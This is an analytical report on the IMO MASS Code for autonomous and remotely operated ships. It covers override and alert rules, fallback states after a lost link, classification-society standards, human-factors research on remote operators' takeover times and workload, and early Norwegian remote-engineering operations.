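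An override's independence from the navigation software matters most when that software has failed. If the software freezes, a stop button that works through it is useless, but a separate switch that connects the helm directly to the steering gear would still work. Independence is harder to achieve for an operator ashore. The Code calls for an override independent of the navigation system but does not mention the data link, so an override could bypass the software and still depend on the same antenna as everything else. An Administration should therefore ask for a separate communication path for override commands.

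The equipment should hand over control at once, but the operator needs time to understand the situation before taking over. A design can satisfy both provisions only if it warns the operator early enough.

It is not always clear who that operator is. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a check of the February draft by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, notes that the draft used "remote operator", "ROC operator", "operator" and "human operator" inconsistently. The four sponsors could not agree on a solution. The adopted Code still uses three of these terms but defines only "remote operator", so a company's procedures should name the person who takes over in each kind of emergency.

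### Alerts

The Code's alert rules build on IMO's existing standard for ships' bridges, which ranks alerts by urgency. Alarms are the most urgent, followed by warnings, which call for attention as a precaution, and cautions, which only inform. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, and the system should keep the number of high-priority alerts low. A single electrical fault can trip dozens of sensors, and an operator who has to silence 40 alarms may miss the important one.

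A sound should direct the operator to the right screen, where the alert should explain the situation well enough for them to choose a response. Only the screens used by the person in charge of a task should allow that task's alerts to be acknowledged or silenced. Other screens may show the alerts for information.

The Code adds several alerts that conventional ships do not need:

- The ship has entered a fallback state or needs to enter one.
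- The ship has left its Operational Envelope but cannot enter a fallback state.
- A failure has removed a backup or otherwise made operation much riskier.
- A critical system has exceeded its design limits or is about to.
- The ROC has a problem of its own, such as a power failure.

The warning that a system is about to exceed its limits is especially useful, because it gives people time to prepare.

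The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system "at all times". Masters presumably need not watch a screen constantly, since they have to sleep. A portable device that wakes the master would be one way to comply. When the link is down, the ROC can tell the master only that it has lost contact with the ship, and cannot pass on a fire alarm from it. Alert messages contain very little data, so a slow backup channel reserved for them could largely solve this problem.

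Another rule written for crewed ships can lose its purpose when nobody is on board. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. On a ship with no crew, only the alarm at a control station ashore can bring help, and that alarm depends on the link.

### From a design limit to an emergency

The Code has several layers of protection to keep a minor fault from becoming an accident. The table applies them to a hypothetical crewless ship in fog.

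| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational Design Domain | The conditions in which one system works as intended | The cameras need visibility of at least one mile |
| Degraded state | A system has left its domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | Visibility falls to half a mile, so the ship slows down |
| Operational Envelope | The capabilities and limits of the whole ship | The ship may sail slowly in fog if both radars work |
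| Fallback state | A predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its envelope | One radar fails, so the ship leaves the traffic lane and holds position |
| Contingency plan | Action when the fallback state is no longer enough | The thrusters fail, so the company sends a tug |
| Unsafe state | Operation outside the envelope without a fallback state, which could directly cause an accident | The ship carries on through traffic with one radar |

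The other layers should prevent an unsafe state, but a ship can reach one without passing through all of them. For example, if the software does not detect that a radar has failed, the ship may never enter its fallback state.

Each autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect whether it is within its Operational Design Domain. This is difficult because a faulty sensor can appear to be working normally. For example, a camera with salt on its lens may show an empty sea. Comparing the camera with radar would reveal some of these errors.

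The envelope should cover all reasonably foreseeable degraded states, so a single fault should not normally push the ship out of it. It also covers the area of operation, traffic, weather and data coverage. IMO's model Concept of Operations suggests limits such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

Designers should define and test the response for each fallback state, including how the ship enters it, stays safe in it and recovers from it. No fallback state should create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The record attached to the ship's certificate lists the states, the conditions for entering each one and the order in which the ship should try them.

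The wording is inconsistent in places. One provision equates a fallback state with continuing "at a reduced performance level", which sounds more like a degraded state. A degraded ship may continue its voyage, while a ship in a fallback state has left its approved limits and should be trying to return to them. The definitions are the better guide, and IMO should correct that provision in the binding Code.

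### Keeping the link, and cutting it off

The aim of the Code's chapter on connectivity is to keep enough contact for effective monitoring or control. The connection should keep its capacity after any single failure. Further backups depend on the risk assessment. If capacity falls, the system should send the most important data first, so a collision alarm would go ahead of a routine engine report. Equipment should verify that commands come from an authorised source and have not changed on the way.

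The link requirements can differ by voyage phase and mode of operation. A ship that an operator steers through a harbour needs a better connection than one that software steers across open water. The system should monitor the link against the stated requirements. If the link fails or deteriorates, the ship should enter a fallback state "when necessary".

The phrase "when necessary" gives the owner considerable influence over how the ship responds to a lost link. If the approved envelope requires a link, losing it takes the ship outside the envelope and triggers a fallback state. If the envelope allows periods without a link, the loss may only put the ship in a degraded state, and it can carry on. Two identical ships could therefore respond differently to the same failure because their owners described the ships' limits differently.

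Some delegations wanted tighter rules. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records their view that the work did not sufficiently reflect connectivity and network governance. They wanted an analysis of network capacity and oversight similar to that of the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS), the radio and satellite system that ships use to call for help. The comparison is a good one because a shipowner can install two satellite terminals but cannot inspect the networks behind them, and both terminals might depend on the same ground station.

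Sometimes the safest course is to break the link deliberately. If an intruder compromises an ROC, the ship should enter a fallback state until it can connect to a secure centre, or someone at a separate control location, which may be on the ship, should take over. The ship's security plan should state where control will pass and how contact will resume. If communication fails after a security incident, the ship should be able to maintain its fallback state until secure contact returns.

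IMO did not specify who should decide to cut off a compromised centre. The master may be working there, so the company needs someone elsewhere who can recognise the problem and has authority to act. The isolation mechanism also needs protection, because an attacker who could trigger it could stop the ship. If the ship always stopped when it lost the link, an attacker could also stop it by jamming the link. Where piracy is a risk, a ship that stops in a predictable place is an easy target, which is a reason to have several fallback states and keep some details confidential.

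### Thirty seconds without a link

A hypothetical 90-metre cargo ship with nobody on board is travelling at 12 knots, or about 6.2 metres per second. An operator ashore controls it, but its software can also avoid collisions. Its approved operational envelope requires a link to the operator whenever another ship is within three nautical miles.

A crewless ship's link fails while another ship is crossing from its right at 12 knots, two miles away. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will collide in about seven minutes. COLREG requires the crewless ship to give way.

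**Detection.** The ship and the ROC exchange a short signal every second. After ten seconds without one, both systems treat the link as lost and raise an alert. By then the ship has travelled about 62 metres.

The ship then tries a backup link over a coastal mobile network, which takes another 20 seconds. By then it has covered about 185 metres. If the backup works, the operator still needs to check the ship's position and the traffic. If that takes a minute, the ship travels about another 370 metres.

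**Fallback.** If the backup fails, the ship is outside its envelope and has about six and a half minutes before it would collide with the other ship. That is enough time for the software to turn behind the other ship. Stopping could also work, because the crossing point is still about 2,430 metres away and IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship up to 15 ship lengths, 1,350 metres here, to stop from full speed.

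The result changes if the other ship is only half a mile away when the link fails. The ships would then collide in less than two minutes, and the first 30 seconds use up more than a quarter of that time. Only about 470 metres remain to the crossing point, so the ship may be unable to stop. A fixed waiting time that is harmless in open water could lead to a collision here, so the software should begin to avoid the other ship before it has finished trying the backup link.

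The four obvious fallback states suit different conditions:

| Fallback state | Works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | In open water with room to drift | A one-knot current carries the ship a mile every hour |
| Holding position | During a short failure away from traffic | Needs power, thrusters and a reliable position |
| Anchoring | In shallow water with a suitable seabed | Impossible in deep water, and the anchor may drag or damage a cable |
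| Continuing | In traffic or a channel that a stopped ship would block | Relies on software that nobody ashore can correct |

Near traffic, the best response would be for the ship to continue just long enough to give way, slow down once clear, and then hold position or anchor outside the traffic lane. If the ship had no collision-avoidance software, continuing would be reckless, and the operator should have slowed it down before it came so close to other vessels.

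Under the equipment provisions, machinery should tolerate the loss of the link, so an engine should not shut down just because the ROC has stopped sending signals. People or software should also be able to activate the anchor "autonomously or remotely" during a fallback state. The "or" is a weakness, because a ship whose anchor responds only to remote commands would fit the wording but could not anchor when the link was down.

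The ship should also be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state. The Code has no equivalent provision for warning nearby ships. COLREG provides lights and shapes for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances, but a ship that has stopped and can still move does not clearly qualify. An automatic radio message to nearby ships would be a sensible addition.

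When the link returns after 20 minutes, the systems should first confirm that the connection is secure and discard any commands still waiting from before the failure. Because the traffic has changed, the operator should then check the ship's position, alerts and surroundings before ending the fallback state and resuming steering.

If the link does not return, people may have to board the ship. *Evaluation of ship to shore*, from MUNIN, a European research project on crewless cargo ships, identified a need for a special short-range procedure for controlling a ship while a crew boards. It suggested that the procedure should probably use digital VHF radio or AIS, the system through which ships broadcast their identity and position. Without such a procedure, the crew's boat might have to approach a ship that nobody could slow down.

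### What technical standards measure

The 10 and 20 seconds in the example are assumptions, because the Code gives no figures for detecting a failure or switching links. Classification societies can turn the Code's goals into tests. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) already set out such tests in some detail, although they predate the Code.

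The requirements depend on what a failure could cause and how closely someone supervises the function. An operator may supervise continuously, periodically or only as needed, from the ship or from elsewhere. If a failure could immediately endanger people, the ship or the environment, the risk is low when someone on board supervises continuously, but high when nobody on board is supervising, even if a remote operator watches continuously. The bureau evidently considers supervision from shore a much weaker safeguard than supervision on board.

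A higher risk level brings stricter requirements. Critical tasks must continue after a single network failure and while the connection is intermittent or poor. If the operation requires voice contact, the ship and the centre need two channels. Software for critical systems needs both simulation and physical tests, while at the low level either is enough. A centre ashore must have enough emergency power to end remote control safely and either pass control to someone on board or put the ship in a safe state. The applicant must submit calculations showing that the emergency power is sufficient.

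| Matter | MASS Code | American Bureau of Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on the link | Low enough for safe operation | Low enough for the particular function, confirmed by tests |
| Redundancy | Connection keeps its capacity after a single failure | Critical tasks continue after a single failure, at medium and high risk |
| Response time | "Ample time" for people, and an immediate override | Operator can regain control "at all times", with no figure in seconds |
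| Loss of the link | Fallback state when necessary | Tests with a lost, intermittent and degraded link |

The bureau sets no universal limit on delay either. The designer has to state what the function needs, and surveyors at both the ship and the centre then test whether the connection meets it. This is sensible because a one-second delay, or about six metres of travel at 12 knots, is unimportant on the open sea but could cause damage beside a quay, even at a much lower speed. However, a designer could pass the test by choosing a generous limit, so the Administration should examine how the designer arrived at the figure.

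One way to derive the time limit is to work backwards from the moment of collision. In the closer encounter, the ships would collide after about 106 seconds. Suppose the crewless ship needs 60 seconds to turn clear. Detecting the failure and connecting the backup take 30 of the remaining 46 seconds, so the operator would have 16 seconds to understand the situation and act. If tests show that operators need longer, the ship needs a faster backup, more distance from traffic or software that can turn the ship without them.

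Other standards cover only parts of the problem. The Indian Register of Shipping's *Guidelines on Remotely Operated Vessels and Autonomous Surface Vessels* (2021) state that a single failure must not lead to an unsafe situation, and that the vessel must remain safe if its link to the centre fails. These are sound goals, but a surveyor would still need criteria for judging whether a ship meets them.

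DNV, another classification society, distinguishes remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy in its class notations for autonomous ships. It combines a risk assessment with functional requirements and describes the approach as deliberately flexible. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* links this flexibility to the novelty of many concepts. That is a fair reason not to set every number now, but the flexibility makes it harder for a flag State to compare projects.

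IEC (2024), the international body for electrical standards, has testable requirements for networks on board, including how they prioritise traffic and provide backups, but these do not cover the link to shore. ISO's *Ships and marine technology* standard for sending data between ship and shore includes a method for measuring end-to-end communication quality. However, it deals with non-urgent data and leaves out bandwidth and delay, so it would suit maintenance reports better than steering commands.

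The MUNIN researchers suggested designing ships' control systems for three levels of communication: 4 megabits per second, 128 kilobits per second, and a very slow connection for meeting a boarding crew. At the second level, an operator would probably lose most of the video but could still receive positions, alerts and simple data. Satellite services have improved greatly since that project, but planning for several levels is still a good idea because it lets a ship lose functions gradually instead of going from full control to none.

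### Can a master intervene without a link?

The master should have the means to intervene when necessary, but a master ashore cannot control the ship while every link is down. The master can still telephone the coastguard, warn other ships through a shore radio station or send a tug.

Defenders of the Code could answer that the master does not need to intervene before the link returns if the fallback state keeps the ship safe. The designers and the Administration have decided in advance what the ship should do, and the master accepted those arrangements by taking command. This answer is reasonable for a ship holding position in calm, open water.

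A fallback state fails when something unexpected happens. For example, the ship may be drifting towards a swimmer, or its software may have misclassified a row of fishing nets as open water. The master's judgement is most valuable in these situations, but the master may not know there is a problem. A fallback state therefore reduces how often the master needs to intervene, but it does not provide the means to do so.

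The American Bureau of Shipping requires that the operator be able to regain control of an autonomous function at all times. It also requires the risk assessment to cover a failure to regain control, which openly acknowledges that no design can guarantee it. IMO could adopt the same approach in the binding Code.

In the meantime, an Administration could ask for an independent emergency channel that carries only a few commands, such as "stop", "hold position" and "anchor". It would need little capacity and should not share antennas, power or a service provider with the main link. This would give the master a limited way to intervene in most failures. Jamming or a serious fire could disable both channels, so the ship would still need fallback states that work without any contact.

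### Can a ship sail unsupervised?

The Code defines autonomous systems as acting without human intervention, but the people responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from them. These are compatible in principle, because a system that does not need intervention can still allow it. For example, an officer can switch off an autopilot.

The adopted wording obscures this. In the February 2026 draft reviewed by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, "autonomous" meant that automation could control a process "without human assistance". The final version replaces "assistance" with "intervention", the same word that describes what people should be able to do, and adds decision-making to the list of control actions.

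It is unclear what "always prepared" requires in practice. If operators must watch constantly, autonomous navigation may improve safety but will save little work. If they need only be available before a situation becomes dangerous, they can do other tasks or look after other ships. The provision for ample time supports the second reading, because people who had never stopped watching would not need time to regain situational awareness. The Code also allows software to supervise a function.

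Fallback states make the second reading workable. A ship that can hold position safely for an hour gives an operator time to reach the desk and study the situation. In a narrow channel with a strong current, no fallback state may be safe for more than a minute, so the operator should already be at the desk. In either case, under the Code, people should be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". No takeover is free of risk, so an Administration will have to decide how much is acceptable. Experiments on how quickly people regain awareness should inform that decision.

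Suppose an owner wants to send a crewless ship across an ocean with no contact for three days. The owner could describe the envelope to include those three days, so losing the link would not trigger a fallback state. The ship might then satisfy the rules on the envelope, but during that time nobody could take over its functions or verify its decisions, and the master could not intervene.

A ship designed so that nobody can reach it would not comply with the Code as it stands. The rules on human oversight are in part II, which applies in all cases, so an Administration cannot waive them. A government could still approve the ship under its national law because the Code is voluntary, but it should not certify that the ship meets the Code. The Code does allow ships to sail without constant supervision, provided that someone can take over in time.

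It is unclear where the limit on lost contact falls between a brief failure and three days of silence. IMO could use the binding Code to require each Administration to set a maximum period without contact for every phase of a voyage. The limit should depend on how long the fallback state remains safe and how soon help can arrive. For example, holding position is not an adequate fallback for a voyage if the ship's batteries can sustain it for only 12 hours and the nearest tug is 15 hours away.

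## Can people ashore supervise ships well enough?

Under the MASS Code, people should have "ample time" to take over from a ship's software, but IMO left it to flag States to decide how long that is. Simulator experiments and early trials suggest that an operator ashore can supervise one ship in open water, given several minutes' warning. Operators do worse when the warning is short or when they supervise several ships. The experiments have been much shorter than a real watch, so they provide little evidence of how well operators stay attentive over long, quiet hours.

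### Losing the feel of the ship

An officer on the bridge feels the ship heel in a turn, hears the engine change pitch and may smell smoke before an alarm sounds. Researchers call this awareness "ship sense", and an operator ashore lacks most of it. Under the Code, the location of a remote control station should nevertheless not affect its ability to control the ship.

Early tests fell short of that standard. In the MUNIN project, experienced navigators steered a simulated ship from shore through confined waters and anchored it so that a crew could board. A support tool predicted the ship's track, and commands took about two seconds to take effect. In *Final Report Shore Control Centre*, MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015) rejected the project's hypothesis that operators could manoeuvre safely and precisely in this way. They blamed mainly the tool's limited functions and the operators' unfamiliarity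 with how the ship handled.

That explanation is plausible, and the Code's requirement to familiarise operators with each ship would deal with half of it. But MacKinnon and colleagues also recommended a three-dimensional simulation to give operators a sense of being on board, so they evidently thought operators lacked more than training. In any case, MUNIN planned to have a pilot board and handle the ship near port rather than rely on remote control there.

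*Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent exercise, held on the water. One operator was in charge of *MF Estelle*, an automated ferry that crosses a canal in Stockholm, and had camera feeds, laser-scanner data on a chart, and the thruster controls. Three members of the fire department and three researchers acting as passengers also took part. First a dummy fell overboard, then smoke simulated a battery fire, and finally the operator lost control and the ferry drifted. The researchers relied on observation, recordings and interviews.

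The operator felt much calmer than in ordinary safety drills on board, and thought the distance could help with clear thinking. But the emergency could also seem "a little like a video game", and an operator who feels detached may react too slowly to a weak signal.

The improvised remote centre was the ferry's own bridge with the windows covered. The operator could presumably still feel the ferry move and hear some of what happened on deck, so a real centre might feel more remote. The participants also knew the scenarios beforehand and had light winds, good visibility and little traffic.

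Distance limits what people can do as well as what they notice. Nobody could start the ferry's below-deck firefighting system remotely. The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if its crews were busy. They also wanted guidance from someone who knew the vessel. "We are not mariners to a 100 percent," one said. A burning cargo ship with no crew would also need outside help, and could be much farther from it.

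### Long, quiet watches

Supervisors have very little to do when ships work well. The shipping magazine Hansa (2021) considered that, once autonomous systems mature, boredom would probably be a greater risk than information overload when something goes wrong. The two can also occur together, when an operator whose mind has wandered for hours suddenly has a great deal to absorb. MacKinnon and colleagues recount that Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Automation works best when the workload is light and the task is routine, but it can add to the workload when something unusual happens.

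Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of waiting in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Thirty-two people, some of them navigators and others video gamers, supervised simulated ships. Each had to intervene twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to detect the event and take over. The researchers also varied four conditions:

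- 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring beforehand
- one ship or three
- 20 or 60 seconds in which to act
- with or without a decision support system

The length of the monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is mildly reassuring about the first half-hour, but a navigational watch commonly lasts four hours. Participants in a laboratory experiment also expect something to happen, unlike an operator in the third week of uneventful night shifts.

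Waiting for rare events would be slow. If a critical event occurred once in a month of watches, 32 operators would each have to work for a month to experience about one event. A centre could instead insert simulated events into quiet watches, much as airport security systems add images of fake weapons to the X-rays that staff check. A second operator would have to look after the real ship during the simulation.

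### Seconds or minutes to take over

Hansa summed up a dispute about handovers as "Six seconds or six minutes?" Engineers want a short handover so that a person can quickly solve problems the system cannot. Human-factors specialists reply that people need time to regain awareness of the situation.

Takeover times in cars are probably a poor guide to how quickly someone ashore could take control of a ship. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on automated driving, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A driver is already in the seat with the road in view, and may only need to brake or stay in lane. A ship's operator may have to identify several vessels, work out which should give way, and predict where a heavy ship will be minutes after the rudder moves.

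Shipmasters report much longer times. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. They treated a conventional ship as autonomous from the master's point of view, because it runs without the master until the officer on watch asks for help. On average, the masters estimated that reaching the bridge and understanding the situation well enough to make decisions took them 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

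The table applies these estimates to two ships approaching each other head-on. They start six nautical miles apart and each travels at 12 knots, so they would meet in 15 minutes.

| Masters' estimated takeover time | Distance used up | Time left | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 minutes (average, emergency) | 1.2 miles | 12.1 minutes | 4.8 miles |
| 6.1 minutes (average, routine call) | 2.4 miles | 8.9 minutes | 3.6 miles |
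| 10 minutes (slowest, emergency) | 4 miles | 5 minutes | 2 miles |
| 30 minutes (slowest, routine call) | All 6 miles | None | None |

An average master warned at six miles has ample time to turn away, but the masters recalled having less time in practice. In their most recent emergency calls, they had an average of 10.3 minutes to deal with the danger and used 3.2 of them to take over. In their most stressful calls, they had 8.1 minutes and used 3.1 to take over, which left five minutes to act.

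An Administration that compares response times with the time available, as in the AUTOSHIP project, should use the operator's maximum response time rather than an average, as *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* does. If 8.1 minutes are available, a master who needs 2.9 minutes passes the test, but one who needs 10 minutes fails it. An operator who may leave the desk therefore needs a firm limit on the time taken to return and be ready.

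The survey's times could be either too long or too short for a remote centre. They include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk doesn't have to make. But a remote operator taking over from software can't look out of the window or question the officer who called, as a master arriving on the bridge can. A small group of volunteers also estimated the times from memory.

Simulator results are broadly consistent with the survey. MUNIN tested the hypothesis that an operator would have time to understand the situation and take evasive action when another ship was about four miles away, and MacKinnon and colleagues found no reason to reject it. In the head-on encounter above, four miles would give the operator ten minutes.

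Veitch and colleagues allowed far less time, and participants did worse when time was short. In 20 seconds, the two ships in the example would get about 250 metres closer. A first alert with so little time left comes too late to be useful. Human takeover is a reasonable safeguard in open water, but near a quay or in dense traffic, the software has to make the ship safe first, or the operator must already be in control.

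### How many ships can one person watch?

MUNIN's planners wanted one operator to monitor six ships. In May 2015, participants at Chalmers University in Sweden responded to alerts on one or two simulated ships at a time while handling distractions such as radio calls. The researchers recorded the sequence of events, measured workload and asked participants to rate their own situational awareness. Participants generally did well and set sensible priorities, but simultaneous events demanded more of their attention.

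MacKinnon and colleagues called the result for six ships with two simultaneous events "inconclusive" because they had analysed only limited data. Elsewhere in the report, they described the tests of the shore centre as mostly successful. They provisionally kept the hypothesis but did not confirm it, so six ships per operator remains a design target. MUNIN's operator could also call on a supervisor, a captain and an engineer, and the centre would need enough of these staff to support all its operators.

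The later experiment, by Veitch and colleagues, points towards a lower number, because participants performed worse with three ships than with one. They had at most a minute to act, so the result does not show that three ships are unsafe in every case. The experiment also cannot settle which combinations of conditions are safe, because its five factors, including the participant's background, combine in 32 ways, with an average of one participant per combination.

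The main danger is overlapping problems, which become more likely as an operator supervises more ships. Suppose each ship needs ten minutes of the operator's full attention every five hours, at random times. When one ship needs attention, the chance that another already does is about 7% with three ships and 16% with six. These figures assume that problems are independent, but fog or a power failure at the centre could affect every ship at once.

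Companies have begun to increase the number of ships each operator supervises in service. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a Norwegian project that received approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025, expanded to two per operator in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026. On the first three-ship shift, a technician ashore worked with the crews of *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*. The project has moved an engineering role ashore but kept people on the bridges. The technician said that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The trial is useful evidence about remote engineering support, but an operator in charge of three crewless ships would have no crew to talk to.

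Software may eventually make supervision easier. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tests whether AI models that interpret camera images can recognise hazards and help choose a safe manoeuvre. The aim is to let one operator supervise several vessels, although the tests involve only one vessel.

### Trusting the software, but not too much

An operator can err by leaving faulty software in control or by overriding software that is right. Suppose the software makes a dangerous choice in one encounter out of 100, and a nervous operator overrides a tenth of its good choices. The operator then intervenes needlessly about ten times for every dangerous choice the software makes. If one in ten of those needless interventions creates a new danger, the operator causes about as many dangerous situations as they could prevent.

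Operators ashore can find it difficult to judge an unexpected turn, because an autonomous vessel is supposed to leave its planned route when it detects a hazard but may also do so because of bad data or a fault. The University of York's *Boundaries of autonomy* project studied how operators ashore can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to act.

Seafarers start with little trust in autonomous ships. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, March 2026) describes a study by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) of captains and mates, who were concerned about technical safety, losing their own skills and becoming too dependent on the technology, but did not object to the technology itself. Their concern about skills is reasonable, because operators may have to steer by hand only in situations the software cannot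 handle. Regular practice would help, but it would use up some of the labour that automation saves.

How a company treats interventions may also affect whether operators make them in time. In Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, NTNU's Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos ask whether penalties for taking control could influence critical safety decisions. An operator who has to justify every takeover has a reason to wait, which leaves less time to act. The SOLAS rule that protects the master's professional judgement from company pressure does not mention other operators. Companies should therefore review unnecessary takeovers to learn about the system, without counting them against the operator.

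### Displays and alerts

Good displays can make up for part of what an operator loses by being ashore. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, participants performed better with the decision support system than without it. MUNIN's designers consulted six nautical officers and sorted 145 items of information about each ship into nine groups, each with a green, yellow or red flag to show its state. This saves the operator a lot of searching, but a flag stays green if the software misses a problem.

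Alarms are also a poor substitute for a colleague who can explain what is happening. Wróbel and colleagues asked masters about the most stressful occasion on which an officer had called them to the bridge. Of the 37 who answered, 27 found the officer's handover effective and only one found it ineffective. Eighteen found the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment effective, and 11 found them ineffective. A remote operator taking over from software may at first have only such messages and alarms. Alerts designed to the Code's rules might be more effective than those the masters judged, but an Administration should ask for tests that show this.

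Operators also have to divide their attention between the ship and the people they talk to. On *MF Estelle*, the operator had to keep track of the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers, and told Costa and colleagues that there were "too many external links" at the busiest moments. The operator wanted a view from above, with automatic tracking of people and objects in the water. Short recorded messages could replace some of the communication with passengers. The operator of a crewless cargo ship would have no passengers to reassure, but might get calls from the coastguard, the owner and nearby ships all at once.

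Researchers have studied engine rooms less than navigation. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) criticises the idea that only navigators need situational awareness, and evaluates two support systems for monitoring an engine room from shore. The criticism is fair, because a remote engineer cannot hear a worn bearing or feel an unusual vibration and has to rely on sensors to detect them.

Self-ratings are a weak way to judge a display because people don't know what they have missed. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues used SAGAT, in which experimenters freeze a simulation, ask participants what is happening, and compare their answers with the actual situation. An Administration could ask for the same kind of test before it approves a remote control station.

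### The case for a rested operator ashore

A conventional bridge is a poor place to stay alert, because officers work at night and may be alone on watch. A remote operator rests better at home and can ask a colleague at the next desk for help. Cameras and radar can cover every direction continuously, and software can flag a small boat that a person might overlook.

MacKinnon and colleagues described a more ambitious way to avoid fatigue, in which centres around the world would take turns controlling a ship so that the one in charge always had daylight. With three centres working eight hours each, control would pass between centres three times a day. A conventional ship changes its watch more often but keeps the same master, whereas under this arrangement command might have to move too.

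Human error contributes to a large proportion of accidents, but this is weaker evidence that automation would prevent them than supporters suggest. People do most of the work on conventional ships, so their mistakes will appear in most accident reports. Remote operation still involves people, and it adds new opportunities for error in software design, maintenance and handovers.

Accident statistics also leave out the accidents that crews prevent. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, 38 masters had been called to the bridge in an emergency, about 11 times each on average, or roughly 420 times in total. Most of these emergencies presumably ended without an accident. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 80 of them involving human error, while its crews prevent another 1,000. If automation avoids 60 of the 80 but fails to prevent 100 of the 1,000, the total rises to 140. If it fails to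 prevent only 20, the total falls to 60. Human error was involved in 80% of accidents before automation in both cases, so that share cannot show whether automation would make the fleet safer.

According to *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis at Leiden University, Wróbel and colleagues argued in 2017 that autonomous vessels would have caused fewer accidents than crewed ones did. Such estimates, which are based on past accidents, depend heavily on how well the analyst assumes the technology would have worked.

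Direct evidence will take years to collect. Suppose ten remotely supervised ships operate for three years without a serious accident. That record would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one serious accident per ten ships per year. Conventional cargo ships almost certainly have a lower rate already. The benefits of rest and better sensors are plausible reasons to try remote supervision, but the accident record does not yet show that it is safer.

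### The Code's assumptions about human readiness

Some of the Code's provisions on readiness fit the evidence better than others.

| Assumption in the Code | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People can take over if they have ample time and information | Supports it for one ship in open water |
| A second ship may make it necessary to review a centre's approval | Supports it, since people did worse with three ships than with one |
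| People can always take over "without risk to the outcome of the task" | Contradicts it when only seconds are available |
| A control station's location need not affect control of the ship | Contradicts it for close manoeuvring with MUNIN's tools, but newer tools may do better |
| Well-designed duties can keep operators attentive | Largely untested beyond half an hour |
| Remote operators need at least the qualifications STCW requires | Untested across the full range of an officer's work |

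The experiment by Veitch and colleagues bears on the last assumption. Navigators and gamers both had skills that transferred to remote supervision, and neither group outperformed the other. But the participants dealt with two brief events in a simulator and did not have to plan a voyage, judge whether a damaged ship could continue or direct a rescue. The result is a good reason to test which parts of an officer's training remote operators need, but not yet a good reason to drop the STCW minimum or hire operators without seagoing experience.

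Administrations can already use the Code to fill some of these gaps. According to IMO, remote operators should take part in validating a ship's systems in "real-case scenarios" before the ship and the centre receive their certificates. An Administration could require some of those tests to run several hours into a night watch, with the full number of ships and a failure the operators do not expect. It should base the approved limits on the slowest safe response, and repeat the test when the company wants to add another ship.

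## How have flag States and operators put remote command into practice?

In the best-documented operations so far, only small vessels with nobody on board have had a master ashore. Cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated systems still carry crews, and the first position taken off these ships has been the chief engineer's. The table shows four operations as of late 2026.

| Operation | People on board | Master | Work done from shore |
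|---|---|---|---|
| *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese* (Norway) | Two on *Marit*, probably two on *Yara Birkeland* | On board | The chief engineer's work |
| *Reach Remote 1* (Norway) | None | At a remote operations centre | Navigation, engineering and surveying |
| Four MEGURI 2040 ships (Japan) | A crew on each | Presumably on board | Monitoring, route planning and engine support |
| XOCEAN's survey vessels (United Kingdom) | None | At a remote operations centre | Navigation and surveying |

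### Norway: the engineer goes ashore first

*Yara Birkeland* is an 80-metre electric container ship that takes fertiliser from Porsgrunn to Brevik, in southern Norway. Kongsberg, which supplied its control systems, originally expected remote operation in 2019 and fully autonomous operation from 2020. The ship began with a crew of five, according to Kongsberg, though part of the trade press treated it as crewless from the start, as Blenkey did in *Zero-emission, zero-crew box ship makes first trip*. The crew later fell to three, and the company planned to cut it to two when the technician moved ashore. People stayed on the bridge at all times because the law required it.

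Moving the chief engineer ashore also took longer than planned. In 2024, Kongsberg expected full approval within the year for one chief engineer to look after *Yara Birkeland* and two electric barges, *Marit* and *Therese*, from shore. The barges carry goods across the Oslofjord for the grocery retailer ASKO. The first approval came only in July 2025. By June 2026, all three ships were sailing with their chief engineer at a remote centre, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that works with Kongsberg on autonomous shipping.

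The partners next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. This order fits both the treaties and the MASS Code. STCW already lets engineers be on call, so the engineer's job was the easiest to move, and the Code's on-board rule requires the captain to leave last. The last step is much bigger than the first two because it takes the captain off the ship and leaves no one on board to do physical work.

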